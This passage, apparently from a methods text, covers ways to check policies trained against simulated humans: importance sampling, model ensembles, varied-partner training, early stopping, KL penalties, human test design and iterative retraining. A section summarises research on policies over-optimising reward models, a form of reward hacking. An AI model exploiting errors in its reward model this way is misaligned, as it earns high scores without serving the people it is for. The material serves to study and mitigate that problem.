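The matrix can also be inconclusive. In *MOCHI*, Wang, Sahebi and Brusilovsky applied it to records of 86 students in a programming course, with five policies and three student models. Under Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, the best policy was one that used the same model to choose the question with the largest predicted reward, so this result is weak evidence for the policy. Under both of the other models, the best policy was one that set the questions students were furthest from mastering. The researchers had expected that policy to do badly because it would always choose the hardest problems.

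Even this agreement was fragile. The student models simulate knowledge, so the researchers needed another formula to convert it into a test score. When they replaced ordinary linear regression with a version that guards against overfitting, the mastery policy fell from first place to fourth under one of the two models. Many of the differences were small, and no students tried the policies, so the study doesn't show which model was right. Wang, Sahebi and Brusilovsky point out that nobody knows how many student models are enough, since the next one might reverse the result.

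### Reweighting recorded data

If an earlier policy made some of its choices at random, a designer can estimate a new policy's score without a human model. In *importance sampling*, each recorded interaction receives the weight

w = ∏ p_new(a_t) / p_old(a_t),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old policies give to the action taken at step t. The weighted average of the recorded scores is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's score. The responses in it come from real people, so there are no errors in a human model to exploit.

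The method works only for short interactions or small changes. Suppose the old tutor chose between a worked example and a problem by tossing a coin, and the new one always makes a definite choice. A student's record counts only if every toss matched the new tutor's choice. With 20 choices, this happens about once in a million records, and with 50, about once in 10¹⁵.

An importance sampling estimate can be right on average and still mislead in most cases. A policy that matches no record gets an estimate of zero, however good it is, so it ranks below a worse policy that matches a few. Doroudi reports that the method can rank the worse of two policies higher more often than not.

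In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues used an unbiased method of this kind to choose policies for ordering the concepts in a game, then tested the best ones with 2,000 students. The adaptive policy scored 32% better on their measure of achievement and significantly outperformed both a random order and an expert's. The measure counted progress in the game, so the result doesn't show that students learned more.

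### Using disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of models of human behaviour used together so that disagreement among them can indicate error. Suppose policies A and B receive these scores when tested with five such models.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Lowest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 82 | 40 | 79 | 71.8 | 40 | 16.0 |
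| B | 68 | 66 | 70 | 65 | 67 | 67.2 | 65 | 1.7 |

A has the higher mean, but B has the higher score in the worst case. A penalised score allows choices in between:

penalised score = mean − k × standard deviation.

A wins if k is below about 0.32, and B wins if it is above. At k = 1, A scores 55.8 and B 65.5. If the models differ mainly in how high they score everyone, the designer should first subtract the baseline's score under each model, for the reason the fractions experiment showed.

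The right k depends on how often the models have been wrong before. A designer with results from past human trials can choose a k at which the penalised score would have been below the real one in, say, nine trials out of ten. Without such results, the designer can leave out each model in turn, treat it as the real population, and see which k leads to the policies that do best with it. This second method can't account for errors that all the models share.

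Choosing B, the cautious option, gives up about 12 points if people resemble the four models that score A higher, while choosing A loses 25 if they resemble Model 4. A is therefore the better choice unless there is at least a 32% chance that Model 4 is right (12/37). Worst-case scoring ignores this probability, so one badly built model can rule out a good policy. It also tends to favour policies close to current practice, because models usually disagree most about how people will react to something new. Before choosing, the designer should read some of Model 4's simulated interactions with A to find out whether the low score comes from a plausible human reaction or a fault in the model.

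### When the models share their errors

Without Model 4 in the example, the standard deviations of A and B both become about 1.5, and A wins by 12 points whatever the value of k. If people behave like Model 4, the remaining ensemble is wrong, and nothing in its results reveals the error.

More members don't solve this problem if they share data or assumptions. Suppose each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. With m models, the error of their mean has variance

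σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m),

but the expected variance between the models is only σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 10, ρ = 0.8 and five models, the mean is typically wrong by about 9.2 points, while the models differ by only about 4.5. With 100 models, the error is still about 9.0. If the errors were independent, five models would differ by about 10 points, and their mean would be wrong by only 4.5. Disagreement therefore overstates the error of the mean when models are independent and understates it when they have the same faults.

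Most of the experimental evidence on ensembles comes from reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which set the output layer's starting values and the order of the data. They used a much larger reward model in place of people and, in some experiments, reversed a quarter of its judgements to imitate disagreement between human raters.

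Coste and colleagues optimised policies for the ensemble's mean score, its lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the *variance*. Because variance is in squared units, the right multiple changes if the scores are rescaled, unlike k above. They used 0.5 in their main best-of-n experiments because it gave the best results with the large model, though many other values also worked well. A designer who needs people to judge the results can't tune the multiple this way.

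With reversed judgements, optimising the mean still led to over-optimisation. The mean gives little protection when one member greatly overrates a reply. The other two scores prevented over-optimisation in searches through up to 12,500 replies. At the end of these searches, the ensembles' policies scored up to about 75% higher than the average policy optimised for a single reward model. Some of this advantage may come from a late decline in the single-model policies' scores, which stopping those searches earlier could also have prevented.

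With reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large and reduced performance considerably.

These conditions favoured an ensemble because the reversed judgements were random, so they didn't push every member in the same direction. But human raters can have consistent biases. If they all slightly favoured longer replies, five reward models trained on their choices would learn the same preference and would all overrate a long, poor reply.

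Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their final training. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated over-optimisation, because their members still shared some errors.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute an ensemble needs by giving one network three output layers in place of three separate reward models. Policies trained this way did about as well as those trained with a full ensemble, again with a larger reward model as the judge. But the three outputs share almost the whole network, so an error in the shared part will affect them all.

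Simulated users can share a weakness. Five role-players that use the same language model with different personas may all be too patient, and a cautious score would not reveal it. An ensemble that combines a role-player, a model fine-tuned on real users and a set of hand-written rules is more likely to differ in the cases that matter. In *Hanabi*, adding a single hand-written bot to the test exposed flaws in a policy that had scored well with the learned proxies.

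### Training with varied partners

A designer can also use several human models during training, so that the policy has to cope with different kinds of people. Such training usually draws one partner at random for each game, so it maximises the average score over partners. This is less cautious than worst-case scoring, but the policy can observe its partner and adapt, which a fixed choice between A and B doesn't allow.

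*Fictitious Co-Play* is a well-known method for training a policy to play cooperative games without human data. The designer trains several policies separately in self-play, each from a different random start, and keeps copies from earlier in training as less skilled partners. A new policy then learns to play with this frozen population. It can't rely on one partner's habits, but it may never meet strategies that people use and self-play doesn't produce.

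Liang and colleagues address this limitation with *GAMMA* (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation). One part of a network converts a recorded game into a list of numbers, z, that summarises the player's style. Another part predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Choosing a new z for each training game gives the policy a different partner every time, often with a style between those in the data.

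The recordings can come from artificial players, people or both. In the combined version, GAMMA first learns from a large number of artificial games. The researchers then adjust the network using 20 to 50 human games, find the average z of the human players, and draw training partners from near that average. The human data is used mainly to identify which styles matter, and this takes much less data than learning to play from scratch.

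Liang and colleagues tested nine policies with 80 new players in two *Overcooked* kitchens. One was the most complex of Carroll and colleagues' layouts. The other was a new version of it in which players could make onion or tomato soup, so a player who misread the partner's plan could ruin a dish. The researchers trained each policy five times and picked one copy at random for each round, so the results don't depend on one lucky training run.

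GAMMA improved on every method that trained with artificial players. In the two-soup kitchen, for example, the best of these methods scored 64 with people, while GAMMA trained on the same population scored 88. The version that also used human data did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest existing method by 60% in one and 43% in the other.

The results also support using human data, although populations of artificial players did better in some earlier studies. In the two-soup kitchen, the strongest existing method was training with a simple clone, as Carroll and colleagues had done. Replacing the clone with a GAMMA model fitted to the same few human games raised the score in only one of the two kitchens. Generating varied partners from a small dataset is therefore not reliably better than using a plain clone. GAMMA's largest gains came from combining human data with data from artificial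 players.

GAMMA also can't supply a strategy that is missing from its data. One of the artificial populations contained no players who made tomato soup. Neither the policy trained directly with that population nor the one trained through GAMMA learned to use tomatoes, and both did badly with people in that kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues vary the kitchen as well as the partner. In the first stage of their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, they train a population in self-play across thousands of computer-generated kitchens. They then train a new policy with this population, again across many kitchens. The new policy must also predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by predicting its partner's move.

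They tested the new policy in Carroll and colleagues' five kitchens, which it had not trained on but most of the rival policies had. The new policy still came first with people, who also rated it the most adaptable. GAMMA was not in the comparison, so the study doesn't show whether varying the kitchen helps more than adding human data.

Most of the evidence for these methods still comes from models. The table shows how far each study went.

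| Training method | Tested with people | Tested with clones but not with people | Tested only with artificial players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play, in the two studies together | Three kitchens | Three kitchens | 100 generated kitchens and a foraging task |
| GAMMA, trained on artificial players | Two kitchens | Four kitchens | – |
| GAMMA, with human data added | Two kitchens | – | – |
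| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Two kitchens | Three kitchens | 100 generated kitchens and a foraging task |

In the foraging task, two players have to meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goals' positions were new, a policy trained only on varied environments scored about half as much as one also trained with varied partners. This is good evidence that the two kinds of variety complement each other among artificial players, whose habits may differ from people's.

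### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest limit is *early stopping*. The designer saves the policy at regular points in training, scores each copy with a held-out human model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Since this model helps choose the policy, the designer needs a second held-out model for an unbiased final score.

The stopping point does not have to be exact. Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling gives the gain at distance d as d(α − βd), so stopping at a fraction c of the best distance achieves c(2 − c) of the maximum gain. Stopping 20% too early or too late therefore loses only 4% of that gain, while going twice the best distance loses all of it.

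Early stopping fails if the held-out model shares the training model's fault, because both scores keep rising. Suh and colleagues' trained assistant still showed a large gain with a held-out simulated user, although people barely preferred it to the untrained one. The held-out score would therefore not have led the researchers to stop training.

Other limits keep the policy near situations that the data cover. *HCMD-zero* capped the number of updates to its sharing rule between rounds of data collection. Where a program plays the same role as a person, the designer can instead penalise it for playing unlike a person, as in *piKL*, a method developed for the board game *Diplomacy*.

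*Diplomacy* has seven players, who form and break alliances and move simultaneously. As in *Hanabi*, a program that learns only from self-play may adopt habits that people don't share. piKL starts with a clone of human players, which gives each action a probability τ(a), and an estimate Q(a) of the action's value. It chooses the policy π that maximises the expected value minus λ · KL(π ‖ τ). The solution is

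π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

The larger λ is, the closer the program stays to human play and the less it favours moves with high estimated values. Suppose the clone plays three moves with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the moves have estimated values of 5, 6 and 9.

| λ | Common move (value 5) | Less common move (value 6) | Rare move (value 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 35% | 3% |
| 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% |
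| 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

If the estimate for the rare move is correct, a small λ is best. But the records contain few examples of how people respond to a move they hardly ever see, so the estimate for that move is the least reliable of the three. Because of the penalty, a move needs a larger estimated advantage when less human data supports the estimate.

In 2022, researchers at Meta tested two programs trained with this kind of penalty against 62 people over 200 games of *Diplomacy* without negotiation. Both programs scored higher on average than everyone who played more than two games. A program can therefore play in a human-like way and still play well, even when success depends on how other people respond.

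The method needs examples of people doing the policy's job. Such examples may not exist for a tax system or a new kind of assistant, and the designer can then only measure the distance from an earlier policy. This is a less direct safeguard, because a small change in the policy can cause a large change in people's behaviour. An assistant that adds one intrusive question to each conversation is still close to the earlier version, but many of its users may leave. A policy with a small KL divergence from the earlier one can also produce very rare outputs with hugely inflated scores, as Kwa and colleagues proved.

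### What each check can detect

The checks deal with different mechanisms from those that produce false wins, and some of them only reduce an error without revealing it.

| Check | What it can detect or reduce | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with held-out human models | Lucky errors picked by selection, and large errors peculiar to the training model | Assumptions that all the models share, and behaviour that none of them can produce, such as giving up |
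| Reweighting recorded data | Any error in the human model, if interactions are short and the records include the new policy's choices | Effects of actions missing from the records, and changes in people's habits after long use |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | Large errors that only some members have, and unfamiliar situations where their predictions differ | Errors common to all members, however many there are |
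| Training with varied partners | Dependence on one average person or on one partner's habits | Kinds of people missing from the training population |
| Early stopping with a held-out model | The point after which further gains come only from the training model's errors | Faults that both models share |
| Penalties for leaving the data or human-like play | Errors that grow as the policy moves into unfamiliar situations (reduced, not detected) | Strong human reactions to a small change, and rare outputs with very inflated scores |

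## Testing with new people and retraining on what they do

A test with new people can reveal errors that every available human model shares. It can also mislead if the designer recruits too few people, compares the policy with a weak alternative, or keeps running tests until one favours the policy.

### Designing the test

The test should use people who were not involved in any earlier step and, where possible, new tasks. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, met both conditions with an assistant that asks questions before it generates an image. They trained it on descriptions of photographs with some details removed. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the assistant's questions, and the reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered. They then had 76 people try to recreate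 photographs that had not been used in training. Each person wrote a request, answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15, and then received an image.

Each person did three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, in random order. An untrained assistant is the least demanding baseline, and beating it may show only that some training is better than none. The test should also include the best available alternative, such as the same assistant with carefully written instructions, or a policy trained on the same amount of human data without a human model.

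Before the test, the designer should write down the simulated score of each policy, the planned sample, the rules for excluding participants and the smallest improvement that would justify a change. A designer who has seen the human results can easily adjust the simulation until it agrees with them, which hides the gap. The simulated runs should match the human test in tasks, length and scoring. After the test, the designer can use the recorded scores to calculate G(p) and G(b) and find out whether the simulation overrated the new policy more than the baseline.

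Pranav M R and colleagues registered their plan in advance and used the same measures of similarity in simulation and with people. Across four comparisons of the results with the photographs and their descriptions, the trained assistant's advantage ranged from 0.040 to 0.195 in simulation but only from 0.014 to 0.034 with people. The tasks differed, so these figures don't measure the gap exactly. A program removed up to 15 details from each simulated request. People wrote their own requests, typically 74 words long, and may have left less for the assistant to discover.

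The test also showed how to improve the simulated users. People answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one. Simulations with the impatient user could not have predicted this difference, because that user's limit on questions was random and did not depend on how useful the questions were. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and suggest making simulated patience depend on what the user has not yet communicated. Designers should therefore record what participants do as well as the final score.

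Matching the tasks is harder when simulated users follow detailed scripts. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to exchange shoes and then wants a refund instead. Participants who had to follow such a script would not behave naturally. The study's protocol gives them instructions and facts on cards, which a language model updates as the conversation develops. This makes the simulated and human tests more comparable, but the cards also influence what people do, so the designer should use the same card system for every policy.

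### How many people to recruit

Suppose that each participant tries both policies and votes for one. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true vote share of 55%, and accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when the policies are equally popular. If the votes are independent, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 785.

The values 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The variance of a single vote is 0.25 when opinion is evenly divided, and 0.05 is the difference to detect.

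People who play together share an experience, so their votes tend to agree. With groups of m people and a correlation of ρ between votes in the same group, the sample has to be larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, which gives 1,256 votes from 314 groups. Paying each participant the sharing game's maximum of £8 would cost about £10,000.

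| True share of votes | Independent votes needed | Votes needed in groups of four | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 314 | 79 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,256 | 314 |
| 52.5% | 3,140 | 5,024 | 1,256 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 31,400 | 7,850 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample. The sample also depends on how correlated votes are within a group, which a designer can estimate from pilot games. If everyone in a group always voted the same way, each group would provide only one independent vote, and the designer would need 785 groups to detect a share of 55%.

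A test in which each person tries only one policy needs more people, because the success rates of both policies are uncertain. Telling a rate of 55% from one of 50% takes about 1,570 independent participants for each policy, or 3,140 in total. Letting each person try both policies requires fewer people, but the first policy may affect how they respond to the second. Randomising the order stops this from consistently favouring either policy.

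A sample large enough to detect a win may still be too small to measure the gap precisely. With 1,256 votes in groups of four, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the observed vote share. If the simulation predicted that the policy would win 58% of the votes and it won 55%, the designer could not rule out a gap of zero. Many human tests are far smaller, such as the one for *UserRL*, which had five participants, as Pranav M R and colleagues point out.

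### Keeping groups together in the analysis

A *permutation test* accounts for the grouping without estimating the correlation. If two rules are equally good and each group played them in random order, swapping the rules' labels within a group should make no systematic difference. A program tosses a coin for each group to decide whether to swap the labels on all of that group's votes, then recalculates the new rule's total. It repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of these totals that are at least as far from an even split as the actual total.

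Suppose that six groups of four give the new rule 4, 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3 votes, or 19 out of 24. There are 64 ways to swap the labels of the six groups, and four of them produce a result this extreme, so the correct p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06. An analysis that treats the votes as independent gives a p-value of about 0.007, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

If each group plays under only one rule, the program instead shuffles which groups had which rule. The same principle applies when one person completes several rounds. Pranav M R and colleagues had 456 rounds from only 76 participants, so they calculated their margins of error by participant.

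### What one short session misses

People may need time to learn how a policy works. In the shared-resource game, for example, profits rose over three games under the learned rule and fell under the proportional one. A designer who expects people to use a system for months should invite at least some participants back and compare their first and later sessions.

Long sessions also tire people. The typical participant in the image study took 53 minutes to complete six rounds. Random order spreads the effects of fatigue evenly between the policies, but it doesn't show how either would perform with rested people. Comparing the early and late rounds gives some indication of this.

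Excluding participants who leave can reverse the result. Suppose 100 people start with each of two assistants. With the new one, 30 leave and 80% of the rest succeed, which makes 56 successes. With the baseline, five leave and 70% of the rest succeed, which makes about 66. The new assistant has a higher success rate among people who finished, but it helped fewer of those who started. The main analysis should therefore include everyone assigned to a policy, a practice that medical researchers call *intention to treat*.

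Many studies recruit crowd workers, who may differ from the people the policy is for. Those in the image study were native English speakers who earned $12 an hour. The researchers also offered them a $2 bonus for good performance, so that they wouldn't skip questions to save time. The number of questions they answered therefore reflects the payment as well as their patience, and an unpaid user might stop sooner. A smaller test with the intended users can check for such differences. It should include enough people from each important group to reveal an effect like the one Seshadri and colleagues found among Americans.

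### Repeated human tests bring selection back

A designer who tests many policies on real people and keeps the winner will select for chance variation in the votes, even though the votes contain no errors from a human model. Suppose ten new policies are all exactly as popular as the baseline, and a separate group of 785 people votes on each. The one with the most votes will win about 52.7% on average, and there is a 22% chance that at least one policy will appear significantly better than the baseline. With 27 policies, these figures rise to about 53.6% and 50%.

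The number 27 comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a language model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor that had also submitted models. The researchers recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for instance to three.

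A designer can correct for selection by requiring stronger evidence for each policy. With ten candidates, lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.5% keeps the overall risk of a false win at about 5% or less, but raises the sample from 785 to about 1,330 votes per candidate, or 5,460 extra votes in all. Picking a winner and testing it once more on 785 new people usually takes fewer extra votes. The designer should report the result of this final test, since the earlier one overestimates the winner's performance.

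Testing with new participants removes the effect of chance, but not the effect of preferences peculiar to the kind of people who take part. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had become better at what that test rewards, but may not have improved as much for other users. Recruiting more visitors from the same website would not reveal any such difference.

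Checking the votes as they arrive is another form of selection. A designer who checks the result after each fifth of the sample and stops as soon as it is significant has about a 14% chance of a false win instead of 5%. If the test may need to stop early, for example because a policy might harm people, the designer should set stricter thresholds for the early checks before the test begins.

### Collecting data where the new policy leads

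When a test reveals a gap, the usual response is to add the new participants' behaviour to the data, refit the human model and optimise the policy again. The reasoning comes from DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell developed for programs that imitate an expert (*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, 2010).

A program trained only on an expert's actions may do badly after its own first mistake, because the expert never got into that situation. If it makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert met, it can make up to about T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε at 1% and 50 steps, that is 25 mistakes. DAgger lets the program act while the expert says what they would have done in each situation that arises. It adds these answers to all the earlier data, retrains the program and repeats. If the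 program can then keep its error rate at 1% in the situations it gets itself into, it makes about Tε mistakes, or one every two runs.

Ross and colleagues tried this in a racing game on a track that floats in space. More laps by a human driver didn't stop the program from falling off, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each.

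The same loop works for a model of the environment. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) point out that a model may make situations that are rare in its data look better than they are, so optimisation favours policies that lead to them. They repeatedly fit a model, optimise a policy against it and collect new data. Half of each new batch comes from the current policy and half from a broader source, such as an expert's behaviour.

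Without the broader source, data from the current policy would come to dominate, and the model would predict behaviour well under that policy but poorly in the situations that a better one would create. In experiments with a simulated helicopter, an earlier method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first and then levelled off, while DAgger continued to improve. In a human study, a designer could assign half of the new groups to the latest policy and the rest to the baseline and a variety of other rules. The baseline groups would also serve as the comparison for the next test.

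Ross and Bagnell prove that, with enough rounds and a good optimiser, either the loop finds a good policy or no model of the chosen type fits all the data. A good policy is one that does nearly as well as any policy whose situations the broader data cover well. If no model fits, the designer needs a different type of model rather than more data. The helicopter experiments used 50 to 100 rounds, far more than most human studies can run.

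Participants supply the answers by responding to the policy. But the proof assumes that the environment always responds to the same action in the same way, and people may not. If their expectations change with the policy, data from earlier rounds can make the new model's predictions less accurate. Pooling the data from every round, as *HCMD-zero* did over its seven rounds, is therefore safest when the model can account for the policy people faced.

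### A table-tennis robot trained in three rounds

In *i-Sim2Real*, Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022) used such a loop to train a robot arm to keep table-tennis rallies going with a person. They could not record how people play with a competent robot until they had one, so they began by recording each player hitting balls across the table while the robot did nothing.

The researchers' human model consisted of 16 numbers, which gave the smallest and largest values for the ball's starting position, its speed in each direction and where it landed. The simulation drew each ball at random from these ranges. After training in simulation, the robot continued to learn while practising with the real player for about two hours. The researchers added the player's hits to the data, recalculated the ranges and returned the policy to simulation. They did this three times, for a total of 200 real-world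 updates.

The main baseline had the same 200 updates with the player as the loop, but only one period of simulated training, using the first human model. This is a strong comparison because any advantage for the loop must come from how it used the human practice, not how much it had. Five people each trained their own set of policies, then tested them in random order without knowing which was which. This took about 20 hours per person, and four of the five had co-written the study.

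With the loop, rallies averaged 22 hits, and the longest reached 150. Rallies were about 70% longer than with the baseline for the two beginners and 175% longer for the two intermediate players, but the baseline did much better for the one advanced player. Over all five players, the loop's average was only about 9% higher, and the difference was not significant. It became significant without the advanced player, but the researchers excluded that player after seeing the result.

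Each policy also played with two people who had not trained it. The loop's policies kept about 70% of their performance, compared with about 30% for the baseline's. This is encouraging evidence that the policies generalise, but the testers came from the same five players and had spent hours with similar robots.

Most of the loop's benefit seems to have come from the better human model. The researchers trained a new policy with the improved model from the start, then gave it only 35% of the practice with a real player. For beginners and intermediate players, it did about as well as the full loop. In a small check with one player, a hand-designed range of balls worked about as well in simulation training as the learned range, while a much wider one gave rallies about 40% shorter. A good initial guess may therefore sometimes save several rounds.

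Abeyruwan and colleagues judged convergence by how much the human model changed between rounds. The model changed much less the second time, so they considered three rounds sufficient. But this change could shrink even if the player's habits kept changing, because the model kept only the extremes of all the hits so far, and new extremes become rarer as data accumulate.

The model of the advanced player hardly changed between the second and third rounds, yet the robot's policy for that player had performed best after the first. The robot had started to return the ball fast and with topspin, and the player hit it back even faster. The human model did not include spin, so simulation could not prepare the robot for these returns. The researchers consider this only a possible explanation, because they trained one policy per player with each method and could not rule out chance.

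### Training a simulator to pass for a real user

Refitting a simulated user on more conversations doesn't necessarily make it more realistic, because it may learn common phrases at the expense of rare ones. DIAL (direct iterative adversarial learning) tries to correct this by training the simulated user against a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell simulated conversations from real ones. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*. Most of them work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes the mental health chatbot in the study.

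The researchers first fine-tuned a language model on 160,000 sessions with real users so that it could simulate users. After each simulated message, a discriminator estimated whether the user was real. For the messages that changed this estimate most, the simulator wrote eight alternatives, and the researchers trained it to prefer those the discriminator rated as more real. They did this three times, with a new discriminator each time so that the simulator could not keep exploiting the same weakness.

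To check the result against live data, they compared 14 chatbots by their issue rate, the percentage of messages with a fault such as dismissing the user's feelings. GPT-5 identified the faults in both real and simulated conversations.

| Simulated user | Correlation with real issue rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.484 |
| Llama 3.3 with instructions | 0.629 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.3 | 0.528 |
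| After one adversarial round | 0.685 |
| After two | 0.818 |
| After three | 0.781 |

Fine-tuning alone brought the average issue rate close to the real one (3.02%), but the fine-tuned model ranked the chatbots no better than the same model with instructions. The adversarial rounds appear to have improved the ranking. But with only 14 chatbots, the 95% confidence interval for the best correlation runs from about 0.51 to 0.94 and overlaps widely with the fine-tuned model's interval. The drop in correlation in the third round could easily be noise. The mix of faults kept getting closer to the real mix in that round, so the best point to stop would depend on which measure is used.

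Zhu and colleagues' simulated users are still easy to recognise in long conversations. Over whole conversations, even the later discriminators were right about 75% of the time, and by the 25th turn nearly 90%. Zhu and colleagues describe the discriminator's final accuracy as nearly random, which was true for a user's first message, where it was right about 53% of the time.

The study also repeated a live A/B test in which the company had randomly given users either an existing chatbot or a version fine-tuned on examples from the simulator to cause fewer problems. Each cell shows the issue rate before and after.

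| Chatbot | With simulated users | With real users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% (not significant) |
| C | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% (not significant) |

Zhu and colleagues say that the simulated and live results agreed in direction for all three chatbots, but their figures for chatbot C point in opposite directions. The simulation clearly matched the live result only for chatbot A, where it correctly showed that the new version was worse. The simulation was run after the real outcome was known. The simulated user was fine-tuned without adversarial training, so the A/B test provides no evidence about DIAL's main addition. Zhu and colleagues have not yet used the simulator to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, which would be a much harder test.

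### When to stop

Before the first round, the designer should set a maximum number of rounds and reserve enough participants for a final test. After each round, the designer can use the new data to help decide whether another round is worthwhile.

| Result with new participants | Likely reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts people badly, but fits them well after retraining | The policy led to situations missing from the old data | Optimise again and test on new people |
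| The model still fits badly after retraining | It can't represent something that people do | Change the type of model |
| The model predicts behaviour well, but people dislike the policy | The objective leaves out something they care about | Change the objective |
| The predictions are accurate, and the policy beats the baseline by the planned margin | The loop has done its job | Confirm the result and stop |
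| The predictions are accurate, but another round promises only a tiny gain | Little improvement remains for this model and objective | Stop and keep the best policy so far |

The designer can rarely measure the improvement from a single round. Detecting a gain of one percentage point would take about 31,400 votes in groups of four. Comparing the policy with the original baseline after several rounds is more practical. The latest policy may not be the best, as the advanced table-tennis player's results show, so the designer should save every version and test the chosen one again on new people.

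Neither a simulated score that has stopped rising nor a human model that has stopped changing is a sufficient reason to stop. *Performative Prediction* shows that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β, where ε is the most that a one-unit change in the predictive model can shift the data, and γ and β are the minimum curvature and the smoothness of the loss function. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance to that point at least halves in each round and falls below 1% of its original size within seven rounds. The condition doesn't guarantee that the stable point is a good one, and the proof doesn't cover policies that are large neural networks.

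*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that repeated training on generated text can also lose some of the variety in the original data, a problem known as *model collapse*. If a designer refits a simulated user on its own conversations, unusual users may gradually disappear from both the training data and the test. The training data and the test would then increasingly agree while the simulation became less like real people.

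Fresh human data prevents this, but if it is all collected under the current policy, the loop can still settle on a stable but inferior solution. To look for a better one, the designer can give a random group of users a very different policy for several weeks, and wait until they are used to it before comparing them with other users.
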